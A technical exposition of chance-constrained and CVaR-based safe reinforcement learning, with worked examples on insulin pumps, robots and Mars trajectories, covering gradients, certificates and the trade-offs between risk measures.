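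Computing two ideal actions for every state is impractical in large problems, so Shen and colleagues also describe a simpler procedure. It trains several controllers under different limits, then uses a small linear program to find the best pair and the probability of choosing each. The linear program averages the return and safety of whole episodes, as if one toss at the start decided the controller, but the published procedure makes a new toss at every step. In the example of the route with two lanes, the failure rate was 10% with a single toss for both stretches and 19% with separate tosses. A designer who switches controllers at every step therefore has to measure the failure rate of the combination itself.

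### Failures of different severity

A chance constraint counts failures and ignores how bad they are. Here again are the three invented controllers from the first section:

| Controller | Share of episodes that fail | Return in a failure | Mean return | Allowed at δ = 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | −200 | 94 | No |
| B | 0.5% | −200 | 88.55 | Yes |
| C | 0.5% | −2,000 | 89.5 | Yes |

The constraint rules out A, and training then selects C, which has a slightly higher mean return than B but failures ten times as bad. An expected-damage limit of 5 led training to select A instead.

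One way to account for severity is to add a stricter constraint on worse outcomes. If at most 1% of episodes may fail and at most 0.1% may have a return below −1,000, only B complies. This works well when natural thresholds exist, such as 70 and 54 mg/dL for blood glucose. Each constraint still ignores severity beyond its threshold, so a return of −1,001 counts the same as −100,000. Conditional value at risk averages the worst outcomes, so it accounts for their size without a list of thresholds.

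The objection doesn't apply to some systems. If every failure destroys the aircraft, failures differ little in severity, so the designer needs to control how often they happen.

### After the first failure

Once an episode has failed, the constraint no longer restricts the controller for the rest of it. The best strategy is then to maximize reward as if there were no safety requirement, and Schmid and colleagues found that their optimal controllers did this.

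In one example, a simulated vehicle had to stay out of a restricted area with 90% probability. Under the exact chance constraint, a vehicle that entered the area carried on through it, because leaving no longer helped satisfy the constraint. With a penalty for every unsafe step, the vehicle left as soon as it could. If an insulin pump behaved the first way, a patient whose glucose had dropped below the limit once would have no protection against a second, deeper drop.

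The penalty per step has its own weakness. In the fishery, the controller with this repeated penalty protected the stock until near the end, then crashed it for a larger catch because few steps remained in which to incur the penalty. The controller under the exact constraint did this earlier, fishing whatever was left if the stock was already at high risk.

This does not matter if failure ends the task, as when a drone crashes. Where harm can continue, the designer can keep an expected-cost limit alongside the chance constraint. The chance constraint then restricts how many episodes fail, while the expected-cost limit encourages the controller to leave the unsafe region quickly by penalizing every further unsafe step. The chance constraint used by Shen and colleagues offers partial protection because it applies again as soon as the system returns to a safe state, but not while the system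 is unsafe.

### Complying by coin toss

Randomising between controllers can also satisfy the constraint while exposing some people to a risk of failure above δ. Suppose an operator uses A in a randomly chosen third of episodes and C in the rest. The overall failure probability is 2%/3 + 2 × 0.5%/3 = 1%, so the mixture satisfies a limit of 1%, and its mean return is 91 instead of C's 89.5. But the episodes that use A still have a 2% probability of failure, which would violate the constraint if A were used alone.

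One argument for the coin toss is that everyone faces a 1% risk before it, the same as with a single controller that fails in 1% of episodes. If nobody can act on the result, it's hard to say what the people affected have lost. The argument is weaker if the result is visible to the operator, who then knowingly runs a controller with a 2% failure rate on a particular patient. A designer who objects to that can require each controller in the mixture to meet the limit separately. In this example, the stricter rule lowers mean return by 1.5 points.

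The same thing can happen without a coin if the constraint averages over starting conditions. A pump that fails in 10% of runs for one patient in ten, and never for anyone else, also has an overall failure rate of 1%. Requiring the limit to hold from every starting state prevents this, as long as the state includes whatever distinguishes the patients. But it doesn't rule out the coin, because the flipping-based policy meets its limit from every safe state and still chooses its actions at random.

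In an extreme version, one of the two options is to fail on purpose. Schmid, Miller and colleagues simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely in 60% of runs while using as little drive power as possible. The standard solution was to "give up" in some runs, staying near the start and using almost no power, and to take a long, safe route in the others. This was the correct solution to the problem as stated, because the failed runs lowered the average power use and the constraint allowed them.

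They change the objective so that failed runs no longer count towards the expense. With this change alone, the controller could lower its expense by crashing whenever a run's expense was getting high. The method therefore also ignores safe runs above a certain expense, provided that the safe runs it still counts make up at least 1 − δ of all runs. In the four environments they tested, the expense of successful runs fell by between about 1% and 24%, and failures came from risky manoeuvres near obstacles instead of from giving up. The average expense over all runs rose in every environment because the low-expense failures were gone.

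A permitted failure rate of 40% lets a controller give up on many episodes. With δ = 1%, it can give up on only one in a hundred, but if failing scores better on the training objective than succeeding, it still gains most by giving up on the hardest ones.

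## Training a controller under a chance constraint

To lower the probability of failure, a policy-gradient method must estimate how that probability changes when the network's weights change slightly. Each episode either fails or doesn't, but a small change to the weights makes some episodes slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, so the probability of failure changes smoothly and has a gradient.

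### The gradient of a probability

Let G be 1 if the whole episode stays in the safe set and 0 otherwise. The probability of a safe episode is then E[G]. Chen and colleagues provide a formula for its gradient, which can be derived as follows:

1. P(safe) is a sum over all possible episodes, each contributing its probability p times its G.
2. The weights affect p but not G, because a given sequence of states is either safe or unsafe whichever network produced it. The gradient is therefore the sum of ∇p · G.
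3. Since ∇p = p · ∇log p, this sum is the average of G · ∇log p over the episodes that the controller actually produces.
4. log p is the sum of the log probabilities of the starting state, of every action and of every transition. Only the actions depend on the weights.

The result is

∇P(safe) = E[G · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

where ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the weights to make action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. Chen and colleagues call the estimate SPG-REINFORCE, for "safe policy gradient" and the classic REINFORCE algorithm. It needs no model of the system. After a safe episode, the update makes all of that episode's actions more likely. After a failed one, the safety part of the update is zero.

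In ordinary policy gradients, an action gets credit only for the rewards that follow it. Here G covers the whole episode, so a failure at step 3 also cancels the credit for every good action after it.

This estimate works poorly when nearly all episodes have the same outcome. Early in training, a controller that fails in 99% of episodes gets a safety update from only one episode in 100. Late in training, when the failure rate is down to 0.1%, a batch of 100 episodes has about a 10% chance of containing any failure (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%). In a batch with no failures, G is always 1, so the update makes every sampled action more likely. Nearly all of this update is noise, because the useful signal is the difference between the actions in safe episodes and the actions in all episodes, and these are almost the same when 999 episodes in 1,000 are safe.

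Replacing G with G − 1 leaves the average update unchanged, and only failed episodes then contribute to it. This removes much of the noise, but about nine in ten batches would produce no safety update.

### Learning from near misses

The second estimate, SPG-Actor-Critic, replaces the outcome of the remaining steps with its probability:

∇P(safe) = E[Σₜ Gₜ · q(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Gₜ is 1 if the episode has been safe up to step t, and q(sₜ, aₜ) is the probability that all later steps will be safe if the controller takes action aₜ in state sₜ. A separate function, the critic, estimates q during training.

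In the actor-critic version, an episode that fails at step 15 still contributes through its earlier steps, and near misses also affect training. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle at a distance of 5 cm in one episode, where q is 0.9, and at a metre in another, where q is 0.999. If both episodes end safely, SPG-REINFORCE treats them alike, but the actor-critic version gives more weight to the action that kept the robot a metre away.

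Chen and colleagues prove that the sum of the weights Gₜ · q varies less between episodes than the corresponding sum for SPG-REINFORCE. As they acknowledge, this result leaves out the ∇log π factors, so it supports but doesn't prove the claim that the gradient is less noisy. With an exact critic, the variance of each step's term can't increase, because the new term is the old one averaged over what happens later. However, the terms of different steps are correlated, so the variance of their sum could still increase.

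The critic also has to learn q from whether each episode failed. In the navigation task described below, it had only two adjustable parameters and based its estimate on the distance to the nearest obstacle, so the designers had already built in what makes a state dangerous. A critic without this information would have to learn it from failures, and at a failure rate of 0.1% there would be few of them.

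### What the Safe Primal-Dual theorems prove

Chen and colleagues' training algorithm, Safe Primal-Dual, uses either gradient in the usual primal-dual scheme and updates λ after every episode. With a step size of 0.002 and δ = 5%, a safe episode lowers λ by 0.0001 and a failed one raises it by 0.0019, so one failure cancels 19 safe episodes, or 999 if δ is 0.1%.

The theorems apply to an idealised version, which keeps training the controller after each change of λ until the Lagrangian is within ε of its maximum. Over a long enough run, this version satisfies two conditions:

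average return of the controllers ≥ best return under the constraint − η(1 − δ)²/2 − ε

average probability of a safe episode ≥ 1 − δ

η is the step size for λ, and the averages are over all the controllers produced during training. The proof requires δ to be below one half and at least one controller to be strictly safer than the limit. With the values above, the η term is about 0.0009, so the return guarantee depends mainly on ε. There is usually no way to check ε for a neural network, because the Lagrangian may have many local maxima. The experiments use a "practical" version that makes a single gradient update per episode, and the theorems do not cover it.

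Even in the idealised version, the last controller isn't guaranteed to meet the chance constraint. With the three invented controllers and δ = 1%, A and C have the same Lagrangian when λ is 300. Training then keeps switching between them in the same proportions as the coin toss in the previous section, so the average failure rate is 1%, as the theorems require. But a designer who stops training and saves the current controller gets either A, which fails in 2% of episodes, or C, which fails in 0.5%.

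### What the experiments found

In the navigation task, a point had to cross a square map with five obstacles and reach a goal within 20 steps. Chen and colleagues required 95% of episodes to be free of collisions and trained for 250,000 episodes, in five independent runs with each gradient. Average safety approached 0.95 with both gradients, but SPG-Actor-Critic got there faster and varied less between runs. These safety values are averages over training time, as in the theorems, so they don't measure how often the final controllers failed.

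The multiplier λ settled near 20 with SPG-REINFORCE and near 10 with SPG-Actor-Critic. If the critic were exact, both methods would follow the same average gradient and should end at similar values of λ. The difference may come from errors in the simple critic or from incomplete training.

A second experiment, in a lunar-landing simulation, did test the final controllers. An episode was safe if the lander's speed stayed below 0.9 throughout, and the target was again for 95% of episodes to be safe. Each method had ten training runs, with 200 test episodes per run.

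| Training method | Average share of safe episodes |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Expected-cost limit | 89.0% |
| SPG-REINFORCE | 93.3% |
| SPG-Actor-Critic | 95.3% |

SPG-REINFORCE missed the target on average, while SPG-Actor-Critic met it and varied least between runs. On two Safety Gym tasks, SPG-Actor-Critic reached safety scores of 94.3% and 99.1%, compared with about 89.4% on each task for a Lagrangian method with an expected-cost limit. Each of the ten controllers was evaluated only five times on these tasks. If each evaluation was one episode, the share of safe episodes would be a multiple of 2%, so the scores must measure something else, possibly the share of safe steps.

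None of these experiments used a limit close to 0.1%. At a 5% failure rate, a batch of 100 episodes contains five failures on average, so the shortage of training signal is much less severe.

### Certifying every controller from the same data

A designer who trains and tests many controllers and keeps the one with the fewest failures will probably overestimate its safety, since some controllers do well by luck. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* avoids this by learning how the system behaves and then calculating an upper bound on the failure probability of any controller. The method requires a system with finitely many states and actions, and a simulator that can try any action from any state, including dangerous ones.

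The calculation has three parts:

1. **Rounding the budget.** The method counts the cost budget in whole units, rounding the starting budget down and the cost of every step up. An episode that stays within the rounded budget therefore also stays within the real one. If episodes never end, the method follows them for a fixed number of steps and holds back part of the budget for the discounted cost that could come later.
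2. **Working backwards.** At the last step, the failure probability is 1 if the remaining budget is negative and 0 otherwise. At each earlier step, it is the average of the failure probabilities of the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is.
3. **Taking the worst case.** The true transition probabilities are unknown, so the method considers all those that are plausible given the data and uses the ones that make failure most likely.

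For a controller that takes action a in state s with b units left, steps 2 and 3 combine into

q(s, b, t) = max over plausible p of Σ p(s′) · q(s′, b − w, t + 1)

where w is the rounded cost of the step and the sum runs over the next states s′.

### A two-step example

A warehouse robot passes through two aisles and may spend at most 10.4 seconds close to people. It spends 2.6 seconds close to people in a clear aisle and 6.8 seconds in a busy one. The first aisle is busy 10% of the time. The second is busy 20% of the time if the first was busy, and 5% of the time if it was clear.

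With units of one second, the budget is 10, a clear aisle costs 3 and a busy aisle costs 7. Working backwards:

- After a clear first aisle, 7 units remain. Even a busy second aisle uses only 7, so the failure probability is 0.
- After a busy first aisle, 3 units remain. A clear second aisle uses them up exactly, but a busy one exceeds the budget, so the failure probability is 20%.
- At the start, the failure probability is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20% = 2%.

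This is the true failure probability, because the rounding didn't change which episodes fail. With four-second units, it would change them. The budget would be 2 units, and a clear aisle would use 1 and a busy aisle 2, so a single busy aisle would be enough to fail and the calculated failure probability would be 14.5%. Finer units avoid this but give the planner more budget levels to work through.

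Now suppose the robot's designer doesn't know these probabilities and estimates them from n simulated samples of each transition. The paper measures how far a candidate distribution is from the observed frequencies with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they agree and grows as the data become less plausible under the candidate. A candidate is in the confidence set if

KL(observed, candidate) ≤ [(m − 1) · ln(n + 1) + ln(K/ζ)] / n

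Here m is the largest number of possible next states, K is the number of state–action pairs, and ζ is the accepted chance that any of the confidence sets misses the truth. The example has m = 2 and three uncertain transitions, so K = 3. With ζ = 5%, and observed frequencies that happen to equal the true ones, the worst cases are:

| Samples per transition | First aisle busy | Second busy after a busy first | Certified failure probability |
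|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 26.3% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 11.6% | 22.1% | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.5% | 20.7% | 2.2% |

If δ is 3%, the robot fails the test with 1,000 samples and passes with 10,000, although its behaviour is the same.

The confidence sets also allow for dangers that never appeared in the data. If none of 1,000 samples of a transition leads to a dangerous state, the set still contains distributions that give that state a probability of 1.1%. Lowering this probability to 0.1% takes nearly 14,000 samples.

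The sets describe the system, not any particular controller. If they contain the true probabilities, the bound holds for every controller at once, including one the designer chose after looking at the data.

### How many samples the certificates need

The paper proves that the method works if the total number of samples D is at least

C · m · K · [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)] × a logarithmic factor

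where C is an unspecified constant. With probability at least 1 − ζ, the returned controller then meets the original chance constraint. Its return is within ε of that of the best controller with a calculated failure probability of at most δ − ρ, apart from any error the planner makes. Here ε is the accepted loss of return, and ρ is the margin by which this comparison controller has to beat the limit.

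The first term is the number of samples needed to estimate returns accurately, and the second is the number needed to confirm safety near the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5%, each term is 4 million. For δ = 0.1%, ρ must be below 0.1%. With ρ = 0.05%, the safety term rises to 400 million samples per state–action pair, excluding the constant and the logarithm.

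A matching lower bound shows that, in the worst case, any learner that returns a deterministic controller with these guarantees needs a number of samples that grows at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors. The term for return is the same as in reinforcement learning without constraints, so although chance constraints are hard to optimise, they don't make returns harder to estimate in this setting.

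The upper bound depends on two strong assumptions. First, every action can lead to at most a small number m of next states, where m is known and doesn't grow with the size of the system. This assumption fails for a robot if gusts of wind can push it anywhere. Second, a planning oracle can find a nearly optimal controller among those that pass the test. The theorem bounds the number of samples but not the planner's computing time. Exact planning over deterministic controllers is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

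The tests used small synthetic problems and a simulated battery on a power grid. If no controller passes the certificate, the algorithm returns "unresolved" instead of a controller.

The paper also describes a policy-gradient version that learns from sampled episodes without estimating the transition probabilities. Its optimisation guarantee covers only the average distance from a point where small changes no longer improve the controller, and such a point can be far from the best controller. Safety depends on a separate check on new episodes, which the trained controller is not guaranteed to pass.

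### A constraint between expected cost and probability

The certificates require a small system, so larger problems still depend on gradients from sampled episodes. One way to get more information from these episodes is to combine the expected-cost and probability forms in one generalised constraint. With N as the number of unsafe steps, it can be written as

P(failure) + κ · (E[N] − P(failure)) ≤ δ

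The bracketed term is the expected number of unsafe steps after the first, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. The first unsafe step of an episode therefore counts as 1, and each later one counts as κ. Setting κ to 0 gives the exact chance constraint, and setting it to 1 gives the surrogate based on Boole's inequality.

The bracket can't be negative, so any controller that satisfies the generalised constraint also satisfies the chance constraint. When κ is small, the generalised constraint is only slightly stricter. If failed episodes spend 50 steps unsafe on average, then with δ = 1% and κ = 0.01 the failure probability can be as high as 0.67%, compared with 0.02% under the surrogate.

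This helps early in training, when almost every episode fails, because a controller that reduces its unsafe steps from 50 to 40 now incurs a lower cost. It also helps after the first failure in an episode, because the controller can still limit its cost by returning to safety. It does not help with the shortage of failures late in training, since an episode without a failure has a cost of zero for any κ.

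The safety guarantee follows from arithmetic and holds for any κ in the range. The best value of κ depends on the task, and finding it takes experiments.

### Ranking simulated episodes

Counting failures also leaves out how close safe episodes came to the limit and how far failed ones went past it. In *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026) use these distances to train a controller for spacecraft travelling from Earth to Mars. A standard optimiser first plans a route assuming no uncertainty. A network then learns to correct each engine burn and to choose how strongly the burn should respond when the spacecraft is off course.

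In training, 512 simulated spacecraft start from slightly different positions and velocities and follow the same correction rule. For each requirement, the method works as follows:

1. It computes a number z for every spacecraft, such as its final distance from Mars minus the permitted distance. A positive z means a violation.
2. It sorts the 512 values from lowest to highest.
3. For δ = 5%, it takes the 487th value, the empirical 95% quantile. If this value is zero or less, at least 95% of the spacecraft meet the requirement.
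4. If it is positive, the method subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with the value.

The penalty grows with the size of the violation, so the controller can improve before the number of failures changes. The method also works with any kind of uncertainty that a computer can simulate.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the trained controller on 100,000 new simulated journeys. All of them ended inside Mars's sphere of influence, the region within about 577,000 km of the planet, and the worst missed Mars by about 397,000 km. A second controller, trained with a differently shaped distribution of starting errors, also succeeded every time. The fuel use that 95% of journeys stayed below was 5.5% lower with the first controller than with an established optimisation method.

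The results are encouraging, but there is no proof that training will satisfy the constraints. Chaudhary and colleagues describe their guarantees as empirical and dependent on the simulator. They set the penalty weights by hand, so the weights don't rise automatically when a limit is violated. Up to 5% of journeys were allowed to miss Mars and none did, so this test doesn't show how precisely the method can hold a controller at a limit. The limit on engine burns applies to each burn separately, so a journey's chance of exceeding it at least once could be well above 5%.

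Limiting rarer failures would require simulating many more spacecraft. With δ = 0.1%, the required quantile of 512 values is the largest one. A controller that fails twice as often as permitted would have no failures among 512 spacecraft about 36% of the time, and would then receive no penalty.

### Episodes that never end

A joint chance constraint is often impossible to satisfy for systems with no natural last step, such as power plants. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* shows that it can be satisfied if the probability of a first failure shrinks fast enough over time.

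In one such case, the controller steadily brings the system back to a safe target. Suppose the expected squared distance from the target falls by at least 10% per step, and the system starts at 3% of the distance to the edge of the safe set. By Markov's inequality, the probability of reaching the edge at a given step has an upper bound that starts at 0.03² = 0.0009 and falls by 10% per step. Summing this bound over all steps shows that the probability of ever failing is at most 0.0009/0.1 = 0.9%. The disturbances must also fade, for example in proportion to the distance from the target, because constant noise would keep the distance from shrinking to zero.

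The paper uses the previous section's flag for the first unsafe step. It also adds the current discount factor to the state, because the objective discounts later steps while the chance constraint counts a failure fully whenever it happens. The algorithm alternates between computing the best controller for the current λ and adjusting λ. λ grows without bound if no controller can meet the limit from a given starting state, so the algorithm also identifies which starting states are feasible.

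The paper proves that, under a standard feasibility condition and with randomised controllers allowed, the Lagrangian problem has the same optimal value as the original (there is no duality gap). It also presents a stronger result than the Safe Primal-Dual theorems, namely that the final deterministic controller satisfies the chance constraint. However, the proof assumes that the failure probabilities of successive controllers converge. If training keeps switching between controllers like A and C, λ can converge to 300 while the failure rate keeps jumping between 2% and 0.5%. The guarantee for the final controller therefore applies only where such switching stops.

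These proofs also assume a known model of the system and an exact solution in every round. In continuous problems, a neural network approximates the solution for many states and values of λ at once. The paper tests this version on a numerical example and compares it with predictive control, which computes a new plan at every step while the system is running. With the neural network, most of that computation happens during training.

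## Conditional value at risk: the average of the worst outcomes

In the running example, a 1% chance constraint led training to select controller C, whose failures are the most severe. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for severity as well as frequency. It is the average return over the worst fraction α of a controller's episodes, where the designer chooses α.

The return at the edge of that fraction is the value at risk (VaR). For a return X, where higher is better, Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, define the two as

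VaR_α(X) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ α

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_β(X) dβ

The integral runs through the worst outcomes in order, from the very worst up to the edge, and averages them. With α = 5%, the worst fraction of A's episodes consists of the 2% that fail and another 3% that are ordinary:

CVaR = (0.02 × (−200) + 0.03 × 100) / 0.05 = −20

| Controller | Mean return | VaR at 5% | CVaR at 5% |
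|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 100 | −20 |
| B | 88.55 | 90 | 61 |
| C | 89.5 | 100 | −110 |

Training for the highest CVaR selects B, which has the lowest mean of the three. The failures don't affect VaR, because all three controllers fail in fewer than 5% of episodes.

Many papers describe CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or below VaR. This is correct when returns vary continuously, but it can be far off when only a few outcomes are possible. All of A's outcomes are at or below its VaR of 100, so that average would be its mean, 94. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) explains that the calculation may have to include only part of the probability of the outcome equal to VaR. For A, it includes only 3 of the 98 percentage points of probability that belong to ordinary episodes.

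For a cost Z, where lower is better, VaR is the smallest cost that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed, and CVaR is the average cost of the highest-cost fraction α of episodes. In finance, the quoted level is usually 1 − α, so a "95% CVaR" is CVaR at α = 5%.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Computing CVaR from its definition means finding VaR first, and VaR moves every time training changes the controller. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, removed this step while working on investment portfolios. Their formula, rewritten for returns, is

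CVaR_α(X) = max over y of { y − E[(y − X)⁺] / α }

where (y − X)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of y, or zero if it doesn't. For A at α = 5%, y = 0 gives −80, y = 100 gives −20 and y = 110 gives −210. The maximum is at y = 100, which is A's VaR, and its value is A's CVaR.

This works because raising y by one point adds 1 to the first term and subtracts P(X < y)/α through the second. Raising y therefore increases the total until a fraction α of episodes falls below y, which happens when y equals the VaR.

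The formula helps optimisation in three ways. The number y can be trained together with the controller, and Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that maximising over both at once gives the best CVaR. For a fixed y, the expression is an ordinary average over episodes, so a program can estimate it from samples and improve it with methods built for expected return. The expression is also concave in y, so a search over y can't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one.

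In portfolio problems, the loss is a linear function of the amounts invested, so with sampled scenarios the problem becomes a linear program. A neural network's return is not a concave function of its weights, so the search for a controller can still get stuck at a suboptimal one.

### CVaR limits and chance constraints

A chance constraint is a limit on VaR. Requiring that at most a fraction δ of episodes cost more than d is the same as requiring VaR_δ(Z) ≤ d. A limit on CVaR implies this. If CVaR_δ(Z) ≤ d, then:

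1. Every episode in the most expensive fraction δ costs at least VaR_δ(Z), so their average does too, and VaR_δ(Z) ≤ CVaR_δ(Z) ≤ d.
2. At most a fraction δ of episodes cost more than VaR_δ(Z), so at most a fraction δ cost more than d.

A controller can satisfy the chance constraint and still violate the CVaR limit. Suppose a robot may spend 25 steps per episode in contact with hazards and δ is 1%. In 0.5% of episodes it spends 1,000 steps in contact, and in the rest none. It satisfies the chance constraint, but its CVaR at 1% is 500, 20 times the budget. To bring its CVaR down to 25, it could fail in at most 0.025% of episodes. If each failure lasted 30 steps instead of 1,000, it could fail in up to 0.83%. A CVaR limit is stricter than the chance constraint, and how much stricter depends on how far failures exceed the budget.

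This makes CVaR another surrogate for a chance constraint, and it is often less wasteful than a limit on expected cost. For any y below d,

P(Z > d) ≤ E[(Z − y)⁺] / (d − y)

and the CVaR limit requires the right-hand side to be at most δ for some y. With y = 0 and costs that are never negative, this is Markov's inequality, and the requirement becomes an expected cost of at most δd, or 0.25 steps in the example. A robot that spends exactly 20 steps in contact in every episode never exceeds its budget of 25, yet it is far over that expected-cost limit. Its CVaR is 20, so it meets the CVaR limit.

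In *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) study approximations that replace a chance constraint's all-or-nothing count of failures with a convex function of the cost. They show that CVaR gives the least restrictive approximation in this family.

When the budget is zero and CVaR is applied to the number of unsafe steps, the worst fraction δ of episodes can average zero only if failures never happen. The designer can instead use a measure that is negative in safe episodes, such as a spacecraft's signed distance from the boundary of its permitted region (negative inside), so that safe episodes in the tail can offset small violations.

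CVaR also handles combined risks better than VaR does, because the CVaR of a total can never exceed the sum of the separate CVaRs. VaR lacks this property. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4% chance of causing damage of 100. At α = 5%, each has a VaR of 0, but the chance that at least one causes damage is 7.84%, so the VaR of their total damage is 100. Each robot's CVaR is 80, and the CVaR of their total damage is about 103, which is below the sum of 160.

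### Objective or constraint

When CVaR is the objective, training maximises the CVaR of the return, and returns above the worst fraction have no effect. If B earned 150 instead of 90 in half of its ordinary episodes, its mean would rise by about 30 points, but its CVaR at 5% would still be 61, so training for CVaR alone would not favour the better version.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* gives an example of two plans that both achieve the best possible CVaR but have different average costs. Its method first finds the best CVaR, then minimizes average cost among the plans that achieve it. During an episode, the controller switches to minimizing average cost once it can guarantee that the total cost will stay at or below VaR.

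The alternative is to maximise expected return while limiting the CVaR of a separate cost:

maximise R(π) subject to CVaR_α(Z) ≤ d

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses this form and illustrates it with a maze that has two paths. The short path has a lower average cost, but a guard occasionally appears there and makes the cost very high. The longer path has a fixed cost within the limit and a lower reward. An expected-cost limit allows the short path, while a CVaR limit can rule it out.

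Average damage in the worst 5% of episodes is 80 for controller A, 20 for B and 200 for C, so only B meets a limit of 50. The constraint form suits designers who can say how much harm they would accept in bad episodes, and it still rewards good performance in the others. It requires them to choose both α and d, whereas the objective form requires only α.

### CVaR as protection against a wrong model

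A second formula gives the same CVaR. An imaginary adversary changes how likely each episode is, but may not make any episode more than 1/α times as likely as before. CVaR is the lowest expected return that the adversary can cause:

CVaR_α(X) = min over ξ of E[ξX], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

Here ξ is the factor that multiplies an episode's probability, and at α = 5% it can be as high as 20. The adversary raises A's failure rate from 2% to 40%, which gives an expected return of 0.4 × (−200) + 0.6 × 100 = −20. It raises the failure rates of B and C from 0.5% to 10%, which gives expected returns of 61 for B and −110 for C.

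B's CVaR means that even if B fails up to 20 times as often in real use as it did in simulation, and its episodes otherwise score the same, its mean return is at least 61.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves a version of this result for systems that evolve step by step. The adversary multiplies the transition probabilities by factors whose product over any episode can be at most 1/α. If 1/α is 20, it can make one gust of wind 20 times as likely, or two gusts in the same episode about 4.5 times as likely each, but it can't apply the full factor of 20 at every step.

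The budget covers a large error at one step better than a small error at every step. For example, if gusts are 10% more likely at each step than the simulator assumes, an episode with a gust at all 32 steps is about 21 times as likely in reality as in simulation, which exceeds the budget.

Godbout and Durand note a more basic limit, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero. If the simulator for an insulin pump never blocks the tube, no choice of α prepares the controller for a blockage. A simulator without randomness produces only one episode from a given start under a fixed, deterministic controller, so there is nothing to reweight, and CVaR equals the ordinary return. The same problem applies to the diabetes controllers that broke their safety limits on new patients. Reweighting the training episodes could have represented those patients only if the episodes had included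 similar patients.

Some methods also protect against model error. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) optimizes CVaR under the worst case in a set of possible transition probabilities, so the designer sets the allowance for model error separately from α.

In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) train controllers on synthetic episodes from a generative model that they steer towards low returns. They report that this method outperformed existing robust methods when they changed the physics of simulated robots. Some of the synthetic episodes come from regions the controller has not yet explored, so the improvement may not be due to reweighting alone.

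### Static and nested CVaR

*Static* CVaR is calculated once, from the episodes' total returns or costs, as in all the examples so far. *Nested* CVaR is calculated at every step, working backwards from the last. Each step's cost is added to the nested CVaR of everything after it, and the risk at that step is the CVaR of the sum.

Static and nested CVaR can be very different. Suppose each of 100 independent steps has a 10% chance of costing 1, and α is 10%. The average total cost is 10, and the static CVaR is about 15.5. The nested CVaR is 100, because the worst 10% of outcomes at each step cost 1, and these costs are added over the 100 steps. The total cost reaches 100 only if every step goes wrong, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Chow and colleagues call this kind of measure "very conservative" for that reason.

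Ordinary dynamic programming works directly on nested CVaR but not on static CVaR, which doesn't split into separate CVaR problems for each step. Luo and Delage (2026) note in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that the best controller for static CVaR generally has to remember what happened earlier in the episode.

Static CVaR can also lead to plans that look wrong later, a problem known as time inconsistency. Suppose a mishap occurs in 2% of episodes, and every such episode ends up among the worst 5%. All of these episodes count fully towards the CVaR, so the best plan after a mishap maximises the average outcome from then on. Someone who recalculated the 5% CVaR at that point would choose a more cautious plan.

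An insulin pump controller trained with static CVaR would become less cautious just after a dangerous drop in glucose. It would still do better than one trained under an exact chance constraint, because static CVaR continues to count harm after the first failure, though it gives no extra weight to the worst ways the rest of the episode could go.

### When CVaR is a good choice

CVaR adds little when all failures are equally bad. If every failure has the same loss and ordinary episodes have zero loss, CVaR is proportional to the failure probability until that probability reaches α.

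When failures do vary in severity, the designer needs a credible way to score them. C has a lower CVaR than B because its failures score −2,000. If they scored above −290, C would have the higher CVaR. Designers who find it hard to put a number on how bad a failure is will have the same difficulty with CVaR.

Variance and entropic risk also depend on how severe failures are. Variance penalises unusually good episodes as well as unusually bad ones, so subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean can lower a controller's score when some of its outcomes improve. Entropic risk, −ln(E[e^(−θX)])/θ, gives exponentially more weight to worse returns X without a cut-off, but θ doesn't correspond to a fraction of episodes.

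A greater difficulty is estimating the tail. In 1,000 test episodes, C fails five times on average, and each failure lowers its estimated CVaR at 5% by 42 points. The standard error is about 94 points, nearly as large as the CVaR, and reducing it to 10 would take almost 90,000 episodes. With only 100 episodes, C will more often than not have no failures, which gives it a perfect estimated CVaR of 100.

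Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR can be quite misleading without a good model of the tail. VaR is usually easier to estimate at the same level because it ignores how extreme the worst outcomes are, which is also its weakness. They consider it unfair to compare the two measures at the same level, since each describes a different part of the distribution. In one of their credit-risk examples, CVaR at α = 5% equals VaR at α = 1%.

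The choice of α is the least settled part. Rockafellar and Uryasev list 10%, 5% and 1% as the usual levels, but these are conventions from finance, and nothing makes them right for a robot. The level changes which controller wins:

| α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | CVaR of C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 94 | 88.55 | 89.5 | A |
| 50% | 88 | 87.1 | 79 | A |
| 5% | −20 | 61 | −110 | B |
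| 1% | −200 | −55 | −950 | B |
| 0.1% | −200 | −200 | −2,000 | A and B |

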